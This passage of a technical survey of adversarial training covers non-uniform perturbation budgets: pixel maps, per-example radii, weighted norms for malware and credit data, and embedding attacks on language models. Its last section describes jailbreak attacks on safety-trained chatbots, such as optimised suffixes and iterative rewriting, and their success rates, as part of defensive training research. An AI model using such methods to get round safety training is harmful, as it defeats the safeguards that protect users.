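On ResNet-18, SIP-AT leads at every radius. On the wide network, it gains 2.2 points of clean accuracy, matches standard training at 2/255 and trails it by nine points at 8/255. The results on CIFAR-100 resemble those of the wide network. With ResNet-18, SIP-AT raises clean accuracy from 53.98% to 58.97% but lowers robust accuracy at 8/255 from 14.76% to 11.79%.

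Redgrave and Czajka's definitions explain this pattern. They count a feature as robust if it still predicts the label under the full attack, and they show that SIP-AT lets the network learn additional features that, by definition, are not robust. These features help on clean images and under weak attacks, but the benefit should disappear as the test radius grows.

Maps drawn by people gave different results from automatic ones. Redgrave and Czajka compared the two on CUB-200-2011, a set of photographs of 200 bird species in which people had outlined each bird. They also tested friendly adversarial training (FAT), which uses the mildest perturbations that still cause a mistake and needs no map. These are the results for a 50-layer residual network.

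| Training | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 34.63 ± 0.46% | 22.19 ± 0.44% | 4.59 ± 0.12% |
| FAT | 53.19 ± 0.40% | 35.26 ± 0.44% | 5.60 ± 0.46% |
| SIP-AT, human maps | 52.28 ± 0.21% | 33.74 ± 0.11% | 5.04 ± 0.05% |
| SIP-AT, automatic maps | 57.21 ± 0.20% | 31.68 ± 0.15% | 1.64 ± 0.08% |

The automatic maps gave the highest clean accuracy and the lowest robustness at 8/255. That fits the arithmetic, because they freeze the coordinates with the largest derivatives, while an outline of the bird includes many pixels with small derivatives. Automatic maps also marked some of the background, such as a hummingbird feeder. On this dataset, FAT, which makes the attack milder instead of protecting the bird, had higher average accuracy than SIP-AT with human maps on clean images and at all four radii. The same was true on a second architecture.

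Redgrave and Czajka argue that small radii deserve more weight. They asked 330 people whether photographs from this collection had been altered. Participants almost always missed the weakest changes but recognised more than 80% of the attacked images at 8/255. This is a good reason to report several radii. The result matters less for systems whose images nobody looks at, because the attacker doesn't need to hide the change.

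### Why opposite maps can both report gains

PART gives the important pixels larger perturbation limits, whereas SIP-AT leaves them unperturbed. Since these placements are opposite, placement is unlikely to explain the improvement in both studies. Both methods also reduce the total perturbation in training, which alone should raise clean accuracy. SIP-AT reduces it much more than PART does, since it removes at least half of the attack's first-order effect on the map-making network, while PART lowers some limits by 1/255. This is consistent with the larger losses of robustness under SIP-AT on the wide network.

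The improvements in robustness on ResNet-18 need another explanation, most likely a weak baseline. Redgrave and Czajka's standard ResNet-18 had 74.39% clean accuracy and 28.40% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, while Zhang and colleagues reached 82.58% and 41.63% with the same architecture and training radius. SIP-AT reached 82.34% and 35.10%, better than the first baseline but worse than the second. The maps for this small network also came from a larger, more robust one, which may have helped for reasons that have little to do with the limits.

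The PART results in Redgrave and Czajka's study support the same conclusion. On ResNet-18, their version of PART beat standard training by 5.6 points of clean accuracy and 6.5 points of robust accuracy, but on the wide network it trailed by 5.4 and 11.7 points. Lowering some limits by 1/255 could hardly change accuracy that much, so other differences between the training runs probably caused most of these gaps.

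Zhang and colleagues compare PART with a uniform limit of 8/255 or 12/255, and Redgrave and Czajka compare SIP-AT with a uniform limit of 8/255. Neither study tests a uniform limit with the same average as its map, or a random map with the same proportion of lowered or frozen pixels. Without these controls, the results cannot separate the effect of where the limits are low from the effect of a smaller overall budget.

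### One shared budget with a cap on each pixel

Under a budget map, whatever one pixel leaves unused is lost. Another option is to let the attacker move the budget around, subject to a cap on each pixel. Shirian and Vadaei (2026), in *Don't Waste the Noise*, study attacks under such a rule:

$$|\delta_i|\le E_i\ \text{for every } i,\qquad \frac1d\sum_i|\delta_i|\le b$$

The average change b is set to 4/255, and the caps $E_i$ are drawn at random around 12/255. The resulting set of allowed perturbations contains every L-infinity perturbation of 4/255 that respects the caps, along with many that concentrate the change on fewer pixels.

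On the linearised loss, the best attack moves the coordinate with the largest derivative to its cap, then the one with the next largest, and so on until the budget runs out. In the four-coordinate example, an average of 0.1 with a cap of 0.3 gives the perturbation (0.3, 0.1, 0, 0). This raises the loss by 0.25, compared with 0.10 when every coordinate moves by 0.1. With caps of 12/255 and an average of 4/255, the attack would use about a third of the coordinates. If the derivatives follow a bell curve, it would raise the loss about 1.9 times as much as an equal spread.

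Shirian and Vadaei steer the attack in this direction without changing what it may do. They compute the gradient of the correct label's score on the clean image, average its absolute value over the three colours, and scale the result to give an importance map M with an average of 1. The attack then maximises

$$L(\theta,x+\delta,y)+\frac{\lambda}{db}\sum_i (M_i-1)\,|\delta_i|$$

with a smooth approximation to the absolute value. The added term rewards changes where importance is above average and penalises them elsewhere. Subtracting 1 matters because the term would otherwise reward larger changes everywhere, which only uses up the budget.

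They tested the attack on ten robust networks, counting only images that each network classified correctly before the attack. Its success rate was 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points higher than that of the best of three existing attacks adapted to the same limits. On the WideResNet-94-16 that leads RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking, success rose from 10.28% to 17.98%. With the same total budget, the existing attacks put about 11% of their change into the most important tenth of the image, close to an even spread, while the new one put 19% to 30% there.

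Shirian and Vadaei also included the controls that the training studies lack. The table gives success rates on one group of test images from each dataset.

| Map that guides the attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 23.9% | 24.0% |
| Random | 14.2% | 28.2% | 29.2% |
| Inverted | 14.5% | 25.9% | 23.4% |
| Importance | 19.6% | 37.9% | 36.8% |

A random map provided 31% to 43% of the improvement, depending on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, even a map that favoured the least important pixels did better than no map. So some of the benefit came from concentrating the changes anywhere, and the rest from concentrating them on the right pixels. Too much concentration reduced success, which in one series of CIFAR-10 tests peaked at 20.6% with λ = 0.35 and fell to 14.7% with λ = 1.

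The comparison omits the strongest attacks available. Shirian and Vadaei report that a version of Auto-PGD designed for L1 limits, adapted to their setting, was still stronger than their method. The method's large gains are over attacks that use a shared budget poorly, and they come with larger, more visible changes to individual pixels.

For adversarial training, the most useful part of Shirian and Vadaei's work is its experimental design. They keep the set of allowed perturbations fixed and change only how the attack searches it, which isolates the effect of the map. PART and SIP-AT instead change which perturbations are allowed, so their maps also alter the size of the budget. Testing PART or SIP-AT with random and inverted maps would provide a similar check. The guidance is also practical for training because it needs one extra gradient computation per image, which raises the count for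 a ten-step attack from 11 to 12.

The gains in attack success don't carry over to training so directly. This attack uses importance to allocate a limited shared budget, where changing one pixel more leaves less for the others. An ordinary L-infinity attack involves no such tradeoff, since every pixel can use its full limit at once. Imposing a shared budget of 4/255 on top of the usual limit of 8/255 would only reduce the set of perturbations available to the attacker. The method would make sense in training if the network had to withstand concentrated changes above 8/255, but Shirian and Vadaei trained no networks, so whether it would improve robustness is unknown. They also compute each importance map once, for an already trained network, but the important pixels change during training.

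## Giving each training example its own radius

The pixels of an image can share one limit while that limit differs from image to image. The usual reason is that images have different margins. An image's margin is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer. Suppose three correctly classified images have margins of 3/255, 10/255 and 25/255. An attack with a radius of 8/255 can push the first image well across the decision boundary, but it stops just short of the boundary for the second and far short for the third.

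### Why one radius may not fit every image

Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, argue that the usual radius is too large for some images. They show a CIFAR-10 image of a bird that an attack within 8/255 makes resemble a deer. No such deer is in the training set, so the network can learn to classify everything within that radius as "bird" without making a training error. It then misclassifies similar deer in the test set.

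Cheng, Lei and colleagues (2020) report an experiment in *CAT* that fits this account. They trained CIFAR-10 networks at radii of 0.01 and 0.03 (about 2.6/255 and 7.7/255) and attacked both at 0.01. Both networks classified more than 99% of the attacked training images correctly. On attacked test images, accuracy was 69.79% for the network trained at 0.01 and 66.04% for the one trained at 0.03.

In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) gave a different reason. If the radius is larger than an image's margin, an update can lower the loss at that radius and still move the boundary closer to the image. For example, let δ be the size of the perturbation in units of 1/255, and suppose the best wrong label's score minus the correct label's score is δ − 3. This difference is 0 at δ = 3, so the margin is 3, and it is 5 at a radius of 8. An update that changes the difference to ⅔(δ − 2)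 lowers it at 8 from 5 to 4, but shrinks the margin from 3 to 2. The same update raises the difference at 3 from 0 to 0.67, so it would have raised the loss if the training radius had been 3.

### Instance-adaptive training

Balaji and colleagues' method adjusts each image's radius by trial and error. On CIFAR-10 it works as follows:

1. Train with a uniform radius of 8/255 for the first 5 or 10 epochs. A new network fails on nearly everything, so adaptive radii would shrink immediately.
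2. Attack each image at its stored radius plus 1.9/255. If the network resists, make this larger radius the target.
3. If it doesn't, attack at the stored radius. Keep that radius if the network resists, and otherwise set a target 1.9/255 lower.
4. Move the stored radius a tenth of the way to the target.
5. Attack at the new radius and train on the result. If the network misclassifies the unperturbed image, train on that image instead.

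A radius can therefore change by at most 0.19/255 per epoch, so one that starts at 8/255 takes about 42 epochs of failed defences to reach zero. The average radius settled near 11/255, above the usual 8/255. The table compares the method with fixed-radius training, using 1,000 PGD steps at 8/255.

| Dataset and network | Clean: fixed / adaptive | PGD: fixed / adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.20% / 87.26% | 42.36% / 41.16% |
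| CIFAR-10, wide network | 86.85% / 91.34% | 44.84% / 46.54% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55.11% / 63.90% | 19.91% / 17.11% |
| CIFAR-100, wide network | 59.58% / 68.80% | 25.49% / 24.36% |

Clean accuracy rises by 4 to 9 points. (A second table in the paper gives 90.67% instead of 91.34% for the wide CIFAR-10 network.) Balaji and colleagues also trained networks at every uniform radius from 1/255 to 8/255, a control that the studies of budget maps lacked. The adaptive networks had a better combination of clean and PGD accuracy than any of these, so a smaller uniform radius doesn't explain the gain.

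However, they did not use AutoAttack, and one of their own tests gives reason for caution. On the wide CIFAR-10 network, the adaptive version was more accurate than the fixed one under direct attack, but 4.6 points less accurate (58.20% compared with 62.77%) when attacked with perturbations computed on an independently trained copy.

### Max-margin training

Ding and colleagues' method, max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, tries to enlarge the margins directly. If $d_i$ is the margin of image i, the objective is

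$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{i\ \text{correct}}\max(0,\ d_{\max}-d_i)\;+\;\beta\sum_{j\ \text{misclassified}}L(\theta,x_j,y_j)$$

The first sum rewards larger margins up to a cap, $d_{\max}$, and the second is an ordinary loss with weight β. Ding and colleagues proved that lowering the loss at the nearest point on the boundary enlarges the margin, so training only needs to find that point. The method runs PGD at the image's stored radius, then uses bisection along the line from the original image through the perturbed one to find where the network's answer changes. The distance from the original image to that boundary point becomes the new stored radius. If it is below the cap, the network trains on the boundary point. The final loss also includes a one-third weight on unperturbed images, because without it the loss became so flat that it was hard for PGD to find the boundary.

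The cap is much easier to set than a fixed radius. With a fixed radius of 24/255, training on CIFAR-10 failed, reaching only 10.90% clean accuracy. With a cap of 32/255, max-margin training reached 84.36% clean accuracy and 47.18% accuracy under a combination of PGD attacks at 8/255. Fixed-radius training at 8/255 reached 85.14% and 46.47% on the same two measures.

### Customised training

Customised adversarial training (CAT), a method from Cheng, Lei and colleagues, starts each image's radius at zero and raises it in steps of η = 0.005 (about 1.3/255) up to 8/255. In each epoch, it attacks the image at its current radius plus one step. If the network still classifies the image correctly, the radius increases by that step. If the attack succeeds, the 2020 version leaves the radius unchanged, while the conference version, *CAT* (2022), resets it to zero.

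The reset considerably affects training on images of middling difficulty. For example, if an image withstands changes up to 4.5/255 and the network stays the same, the 2020 rule settles at 3.8/255 and keeps training on perturbations of 5.1/255. The 2022 rule cycles through 1.3/255, 2.6/255, 3.8/255 and 5.1/255, for an average of 3.2/255.

CAT also softens the label as the radius grows:

$$\tilde y_i=(1-c\,\varepsilon_i)\,y_i+c\,\varepsilon_i\,u$$

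Here $y_i$ gives the correct class a probability of 1, $u$ is a random set of class probabilities, and $c$ is 10. At a radius of 8/255, the softened label gives the correct class about 72% on average. The argument is that an image close to the boundary shouldn't get a fully confident label.

An ablation in *CAT* separates the two changes on VGG-16, an older convolutional network, with CIFAR-10 and a PGD attack.

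| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius | 80.32% | 36.63% |
| Softened labels only | 80.25% | 43.0% |
| Adaptive radius only | 87.91% | 38.59% |
| Both | 84.22% | 75.54% |

The adaptive radius alone adds 7.6 points of clean accuracy but only two points under PGD. The jump to 75.54% needs both changes and is probably mostly illusory. Under a stronger attack with 20 restarts, accuracy was 75.17% with the cross-entropy loss but 50.08% with the Carlini–Wagner loss, which uses the difference between logits. This 25-point gap suggests gradient masking, as the same two losses gave 36.12% and 36.8% for fixed-radius training.

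Cheng, Lei and colleagues reported about 73% accuracy under PGD on a wide network. The best RobustBench entry without extra images has 58.09% under AutoAttack, so a true robust accuracy of 73% in 2020 would have been extraordinary. Their introduction also pairs 93.48% clean accuracy with 71% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, but these figures come from different networks. One had 93.48% clean accuracy and 61.88% under that attack, and the other had 89.61% and 71.67%.

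### Vulnerability-aware budgets

Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, replaced the search for a radius with a formula. Let $f_k$ be the probability that the network gives class k on the unperturbed image, y the correct class, and C the number of classes. They proposed two measures of how safe an image is:

$$m=f_y-\max_{k\ne y}f_k,\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac1C\sum_k (f_k-f_y)^2}$$

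The radius is then $\frac{8}{255}\,e^{\alpha m}$ under the margin-weighted rule (MWPB) or $\frac{8}{255}\,e^{\alpha s}$ under the standard-deviation-weighted rule (SDWPB). For standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, they set α to 0.58 for MWPB and 0.62 for SDWPB. The table gives the radii for five possible predictions with ten classes.

| Prediction on the unperturbed image | MWPB | SDWPB |
|---|---|---|
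| Correct class 100% | 14.3/255 | 14.4/255 |
| Correct class 60%, next class 30%, rest equal | 9.5/255 | 11.1/255 |
| Correct class 50%, one wrong class 50% | 8.0/255 | 10.6/255 |
| All classes 10% | 8.0/255 | 8.0/255 |
| One wrong class 100% | 4.5/255 | 9.7/255 |

Fakorede and colleagues argue that images the network already handles well need larger perturbations because a fixed radius hardly raises their loss. In a linear two-class model with loss $\log(1+e^{-z})$, where z is the correct label's score minus the other label's, an attack that lowers z by 2 raises the loss by 0.11 if z starts at 4 and by 1.43 if it starts at 0. In a deep network, the rise also depends on the size of the input gradient, which can differ between images with the same loss.

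Training uses a uniform radius of 4/255 for the first 80 of 110 epochs, then sets the radii with the formula.

### Where the rules disagree

The next table shows the radius, in units of 1/255, that each method would settle on if the network stopped changing. It covers the three images described at the start and one that the network already misclassifies. CAT attacks one step beyond its settled radius, so it would train on perturbations of 3.8/255 for the first image and 1.3/255 for the misclassified one.

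| Method | Margin 3 | Margin 10 | Margin 25 | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Instance-adaptive | about 3 | about 10 | about 25 | unperturbed |
| Max-margin, cap of 20 | 3 | 10 | unperturbed | unperturbed |
| CAT, 2020 rule | 2.6 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| MWPB | 8 to 14.3 | 8 to 14.3 | 8 to 14.3 | 4.5 to 8 |
| SDWPB | 8 to 14.4 | 8 to 14.4 | 8 to 14.4 | 8 to 10.6 |

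Instance-adaptive training keeps raising the radii of easy images, CAT stops at 8/255, and max-margin training stops perturbing them once they pass the cap. The first three adaptive methods reduce the radius for images with small margins, but neither of Fakorede and colleagues' formulas gives a radius below 8/255 to an image the network classifies correctly. Their formulas depend on the network's confidence, which is only a rough guide to the distance from the boundary.

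### Which gains survive AutoAttack

Fakorede and colleagues tested their own rules and max-margin training on the same wide network with CIFAR-10. They also tested GAIRAT, which keeps the radius fixed and gives hard images more weight in the loss.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius | 86.21% | 56.12% | 51.92% |
| Max-margin | 86.29% | 57.12% | 44.52% |
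| GAIRAT | 85.41% | 60.76% | 42.29% |
| MWPB | 86.82% | 59.18% | 54.16% |
| SDWPB | 86.09% | 59.36% | 54.08% |

Max-margin training scores a point higher than fixed-radius training under PGD but more than seven points lower under AutoAttack. The results were similar in the original AutoAttack tests, where the accuracy of Ding and colleagues' published max-margin network fell from the reported 47.18% to 41.44%, while Mądry and colleagues' fixed-radius network scored 44.04%. The max-margin network kept 50.12% accuracy against Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss but only 41.74% with the targeted logit loss. The accuracy of its L2 version fell only from the reported 66.18% to 66.09%, but a fixed-radius L2 network from the Robustness library reached 69.24%.

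Methods that set the radius by attacking the image are especially vulnerable to this problem. If PGD misses a nearby perturbation that fools the model, the method overestimates the margin and raises the radius, even though PGD still fails to find such perturbations. Instance-adaptive training and CAT could both have this problem, so their PGD results are weak evidence of robustness.

MWPB and SDWPB keep about two-thirds of their PGD gain on the wide network. The next table gives their results with standard adversarial training on ResNet-18. Each cell lists the results for the fixed radius, MWPB and SDWPB, in that order.

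| Dataset | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.10% / 83.78% / 83.56% | 47.95% / 49.96% / 50.01% |
| SVHN | 92.27% / 91.45% / 91.06% | 45.94% / 49.73% / 48.58% |
| TinyImageNet | 48.83% / 51.21% / 51.43% | 17.91% / 19.75% / 20.45% |

AutoAttack accuracy rose by 1.2 to 5.9 points in all 18 ResNet-18 comparisons, including those with TRADES and MART. The standard deviation over three runs was below 0.3. The CIFAR-10 baseline is also respectable, more than six points above the one in Zhang and colleagues' study of pixel budgets.

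*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) points out that AutoAttack can itself overestimate robustness. On the wide network, MWPB also raised accuracy under two attacks that don't use the network's gradients, with a smaller gain under Square Attack (from 60.12% to 61.15%) than under SPSA (from 61.05% to 63.07%), which estimates gradients from the network's outputs.

The gain is probably real, but its cause is less clear. The adaptive networks spent 80 epochs at 4/255 and then moved to larger radii just as the learning rate fell, so the schedule changed along with the allocation. A network with a typical probability margin of 0.4 would train at about 10/255 in the last 30 epochs. A fair control would train at 4/255 for 80 epochs and then use the adaptive networks' average radius for every image. Training at a large radius throughout is not enough, since Ding and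 colleagues' fixed 16/255 run had 46.09% accuracy at 8/255 and only 68.86% on clean images.

### What the extra radii cost

Fakorede and colleagues' formulas add very little computation, because they use only the network's predictions on unperturbed images. CAT uses its training attack to update the radius, so it needs no second attack. Max-margin training adds several forward passes for the search along the line, but no backward passes.

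Instance-adaptive training is considerably slower. As written, its algorithm runs one or two ten-step attacks per CIFAR-10 update to choose the radius and another to create the training image. Each update therefore takes 21 to 31 gradient computations, compared with 11 for PGD-10. On ImageNet, Balaji and colleagues used ten-step attacks to choose the radius and 30-step attacks for training, which reduces the relative overhead to between a third and two-thirds. Their ResNet-50 run still took 92 hours on 64 V100 GPUs.

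### Radii set by class

A radius can also belong to a whole class. *Taming the Long Tail* (2026) uses this to correct for unequal class sizes, since a network trained mostly on one class tends to favour it. The analysis concerns a linear classifier that separates two classes, one K times as common as the other. In one dimension, suppose the classes are centred at distances A on either side of zero, with noise of standard deviation σ. The best boundary is then exactly in the middle if the radii satisfy

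$$(A-\varepsilon_{\text{common}})^2-(A-\varepsilon_{\text{rare}})^2=2\sigma^2\ln K$$

The right-hand side is positive, so the rare class needs the larger radius, which pushes the boundary away from it. If the classes are equally common, the radii are equal.

If A is 1, σ is 0.4, K is 5 and the common class has a radius of 0.2, the formula gives the rare class a radius of 0.65. The table shows the resulting accuracy when an attacker can move any example by 0.2.

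| Training radii | Common class | Rare class (worst) | All examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 for both classes | 99.2% | 94.5% | 98.4% |
| 0.2 common, 0.65 rare | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |

Worst-class accuracy rises by 3.2 points, while overall accuracy falls by 0.7. The calculation isolates the effect of class size. CIFAR-10's classes are all the same size, so any gap between them must have another cause, such as some animals being easy to confuse, which the formula doesn't correct for.

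Average accuracy can't show whether an instance-wise method helps the weakest class. With ten equally common classes, a 2.2-point average gain could come from one class losing 10 points while the other nine gain about 3.6 each. If a class contains many hard images, a rule that lowers their radii will also lower the class's average radius, whereas *Taming the Long Tail* recommends the opposite for a rare class. Anyone using these methods where every class matters should report worst-class AutoAttack accuracy.

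### Whether hard examples lose protection

Ding and colleagues argue that training at a large fixed radius fails to make hard images robust, so reducing the radius on those images sacrifices less robustness than it seems to. They measured L2 margins on 500 CIFAR-10 training images. After training at a fixed radius of 2.5, 37.8% of the margins were below 0.05, compared with 20.4% after max-margin training with a cap of 3. But 2.5 is five times the usual L2 radius, so one would expect training at that radius to fail on many images.

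Balaji and colleagues reply that the hard images are often ambiguous. The CIFAR-10 images with the smallest radii tended to be confusing to look at, and attacks at 8/255 or more could change their apparent class. Training the network to keep the original label after such a change gains nothing. But the radius depends on the current network, so a clear image that the network has learned badly also gets a small radius. It then receives weaker training attacks, which may keep its margin small.

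The ImageNet results show a loss of protection at large radii. The baseline trained at a fixed radius of 16/255, while the adaptive method had a minimum radius of 4/255. These results are for ResNet-50 under attacks that target a random wrong label, which are easier to resist than untargeted attacks.

| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 16/255 | 50.99% | 50.89% | 49.11% | 44.71% | 35.82% |
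| Instance-adaptive | 62.71% | 61.52% | 54.63% | 39.90% | 22.72% |

The adaptive network is better up to 8/255 and worse from 12/255. Someone who needs protection at 16/255 would lose 13 points by switching to it. Training with milder attacks doesn't always cause such a loss. In Redgrave and Czajka's bird tests, friendly adversarial training slightly outperformed the fixed radius even at 8/255, though the baseline was weak.

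The best evidence on whether the reduction is necessary comes from SDWPB, which never sets the radius below 8/255, even for misclassified images. Its AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 is still within 0.1 points of MWPB's with standard training on both networks, so lowering the radius on misclassified images added little robustness there. One could test the objection directly by ranking test images by their margin under a fixed-radius network and comparing AutoAttack accuracy on the hardest fifth before and after the change.

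## Budgets for feature data and language-model embeddings

An equal limit on every entry makes some sense for an image, where all colour values use the same scale, but the entries in a loan application do not share a scale. A limit of 5 would allow a five-year change in age, a trivial change in savings and five extra dependants. Standardising the data, by subtracting each feature's average and dividing by its standard deviation, removes the units. It does not account for the fact that applicants can misstate some entries more easily than others, or that a change to one entry looks suspicious if related entries stay the same.

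### Weighting the perturbation

*Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* deals with such data by multiplying the perturbation by a matrix Ω before taking its norm:

$$\|\Omega\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon$$

If Ω is diagonal, each feature has its own weight $\Omega_{ii}$, and a feature that changes alone can move by at most $\varepsilon/\Omega_{ii}$, so a larger weight means a smaller limit. Under L-infinity, these limits are the same as a budget map for pixels. Under L2, changing one feature more leaves less budget for the others.

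Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Supplementary Material for Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, give an example with two features. An L2 radius of 0.5 suits the first feature but leaves part of the second unprotected. A radius of 0.8 suits the second but makes the regions around opposite classes overlap along the first. They therefore want limits of 0.5 and 0.8. The weights are 1/0.5 = 2 and 1/0.8 = 1.25, and with ε = 1 the constraint becomes

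$$(2\delta_1)^2+(1.25\delta_2)^2\le1$$

This is an ellipse. The perturbation (0.4, 0.6) is within both separate limits, but it makes the left-hand side 1.20, so the attack divides it by √1.20 and gets (0.36, 0.55). An L-infinity constraint with the same weights would allow (0.4, 0.6) unchanged.

Dividing the whole perturbation by one number keeps it within the limit but makes the attack weaker than it could be. Suppose the gradient is (1, 1) everywhere. Starting from the unchanged input, PGD moves along the gradient, and each rescaling leaves it on the same line. It ends at (0.42, 0.42) and raises the loss by 0.85, while the best point on the ellipse, (0.26, 0.68), raises it by 0.94. Projecting to the nearest allowed point instead would let PGD reach the best point.

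### Where the weights come from

Erdemir and her colleagues tried four ways of building the matrix:

- **Correlation with the label.** The weight is inversely proportional to the size of the correlation, so a feature with a correlation of 0.6 gets three times the limit of a feature with 0.2.
- **Shapley values.** These estimate how much each feature contributes to the model's output. The same inverse rule gives larger limits to features that contribute more.
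- **A mask.** Training perturbs only the features that an attacker can change.
- **Mahalanobis distance.** This measures a perturbation against the way features vary together in the data.

The paper writes the mask as a matrix with zeros for the fixed features. Taken literally, these zero weights remove the limit on those features, so an implementation has to set their perturbations to zero.

The Mahalanobis distance uses an Ω that satisfies $\Omega^\top\Omega=\Sigma^{-1}$, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. In the German Credit dataset, loan amount and duration have a correlation of 0.62. If both features are standardised and ε is 1, an attacker can raise both by 0.90 standard deviations, but can raise one and lower the other by only 0.44 each. Raising both looks more natural because larger loans usually run for longer.

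The covariance can come from all the training data or only from the class the attacker wants to imitate, such as harmless files. Using only that class steers training towards malicious examples that look harmless.

### Malware, credit and spam

The experiments used L2 training and attacks that other researchers had designed for each application:

- For Windows malware, the attacks added content to files without changing what the programs do. They produced 9,000 modified files, which the detector saw as lists of 2,381 features.
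- For PDF malware, the attack added, removed and swapped objects inside documents.
- For credit applications, the attack favoured inconspicuous changes, based on how each feature correlates with the decision.
- For spam accounts on Twitter, the attack used a simple local approximation of the detector to lower an account's spam score.

The table gives the share of attacked examples that the detector still caught. Erdemir and her colleagues adjusted the radii so that the average perturbation had about the same L2 length under each method.

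| Application | Average length | Equal limits | Covariance of the imitated class | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows malware | 6.7 | 86.3% | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| Windows malware | 18 | 90.2% | 90.7% | 94.8% |
| Windows malware | 25 | 88.4% | 89.0% | 95.8% |
| PDF malware | 1 | 87.4% | 92.9% | – |
| Credit | 0.3 | 66.4% | 69.0% | – |
| Credit | 1 | 70.6% | 71.0% | – |
| Spam | 0.3 | 58.3% | 67.9% | – |
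| Spam | 0.7 | 89.6% | 89.1% | – |
| Spam | 1 | 87.3% | 92.5% | – |

Models with ordinary training caught 73% of the modified Windows files, 11.1% of the PDFs, 60% of the credit applications and 17.5% of the spam accounts. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy only slightly on Windows malware, where the masked model at length 25 scored 95.7%, compared with 96.6% for ordinary training. On spam, the models trained at length 1 lost about four or five points.

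The paper reports that unequal limits did better than equal limits in every case, but the spam result at 0.7 is an exception. The gains also shrink if each method uses its best length. The covariance method then leads equal limits by 0.7 points on Windows malware, 0.4 on credit and 2.9 on spam, while the mask leads by 5.6. The credit result is especially uncertain because it comes from 155 attacked applications, so one point is between one and two applications.

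Weighted training also helped against ordinary attacks with equal limits. Erdemir and colleagues trained the spam detector at an average length of 0.3, then attacked it with PGD at a radius of 0.5. The detector caught 61.8% of the attacked accounts when trained with the covariance method and 30.5% when trained with equal limits. Part of this gap may arise because the weighted attack can use longer perturbations in some directions. To check this, they shortened each weighted perturbation until it also met the ordinary limit. The detector trained this way caught 47.9%, so just over half of the gain remained. After training at length 1, the gap between weighted and equal limits was three points.

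A linear-programming bound gave a similar result. For 1,000 spam accounts and an equal L2 radius of 0.3, it guaranteed that no allowed perturbation could change the answer for 43.0% of accounts after weighted training and 34.7% after training with equal limits.

### Why this evidence is stronger than the image results

In the image studies, an attacker can change any pixel by up to 8/255, a limit the researchers chose. In malware, the attack itself imposes a constraint because the modified program must still run and do its job. The Windows attacks altered real files, which changed only three groups of features. A training method that allocates its budget to other features prepares the detector for attacks that these attackers can't make.

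The comparison is also better controlled, because Erdemir and her colleagues matched the average length of the perturbations, whereas the studies of pixel budgets changed both the average limit and how the limits were distributed across pixels. Matching the length rules out the simplest explanation, that unequal limits help only because they make the perturbations smaller, though it doesn't make the attacks equally hard.

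The mask's large gain needs more caution because the experimenters knew which features the test attacks would change. A different attack might alter features that training left unperturbed. The covariance method's 5.5-point gain in the PDF result did not require a list of attackable features, but it comes from a single perturbation length, and the paper does not report variation between runs.

### What a radius means in an embedding

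Text raises another problem, because a word can't be changed slightly in the way a colour can. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each token into an embedding, a list of often thousands of numbers. Embeddings are continuous, so PGD can perturb them directly, but the perturbed embedding usually doesn't match any token, so no one could type it.

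*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019), an early method, used such perturbations to improve accuracy rather than security. Unlike free training, it collects the parameter gradients from all the attack steps and then makes one update. It raised the score of BERT-base, a small language model, from 78.3 to 79.4 on a set of language-understanding tasks. On images, adversarial training usually lowers accuracy.

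Work on chatbots has a security aim: to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that lead a safety-trained model to give harmful answers. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, introduced continuous adversarial training for this purpose. (The literature abbreviates it to CAT, but it is unrelated to customised adversarial training.) For a harmful request x, the attack looks for a perturbation of the embeddings E(x) that makes a harmful answer ŷ more likely. Training then lowers

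$$\log p(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta)-\log p(y\mid E(x)+\delta)$$

where y is a refusal. A second loss on ordinary conversations keeps the model from refusing everything. A variant called CAPO compares both probabilities with those of the original model and needs no ordinary conversations.

Xhonneux and colleagues set the radius relative to the average size of a model's token embeddings, at 0.05 for Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. If that means 5% of the average length, the allowed region is far too small to contain another token's embedding. Two embeddings of average length at right angles are 1.41 lengths apart, about 28 times the radius. Many jailbreaks also add tokens, which perturbing the existing embeddings cannot do. Robustness to embedding attacks therefore does not guarantee robustness to text attacks, and the evidence for the method is experimental.

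The experiments show a large effect on Mistral-7B, where the success rate of an attack that appends an optimised string fell from 87.5% to 17.5%. The success rate of an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request fell less, from 90% to 77.5%. Repeating the CAPO training without perturbations on a smaller model barely changed that model's robustness, so the perturbations matter, not just the training on refusals.

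### One limit per token or one for the sequence

FreeLB sets a single L2 limit on the perturbation to all the embeddings in a sequence, and each step follows the gradient divided by its norm. Xhonneux and colleagues give each token its own L2 limit and use sign steps. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) also limits each token's perturbation separately.

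A per-token limit is an L-infinity limit applied to tokens instead of coordinates. The earlier four-coordinate example therefore also applies to a prompt of four tokens whose gradients have lengths 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. With a limit of 0.1 per token, the attack's best step has a total length of 0.2 and raises the linearised loss by 0.100. A single limit of 0.2 on the total length raises it by 0.162, because the attack can put nearly all of the change into the first token.

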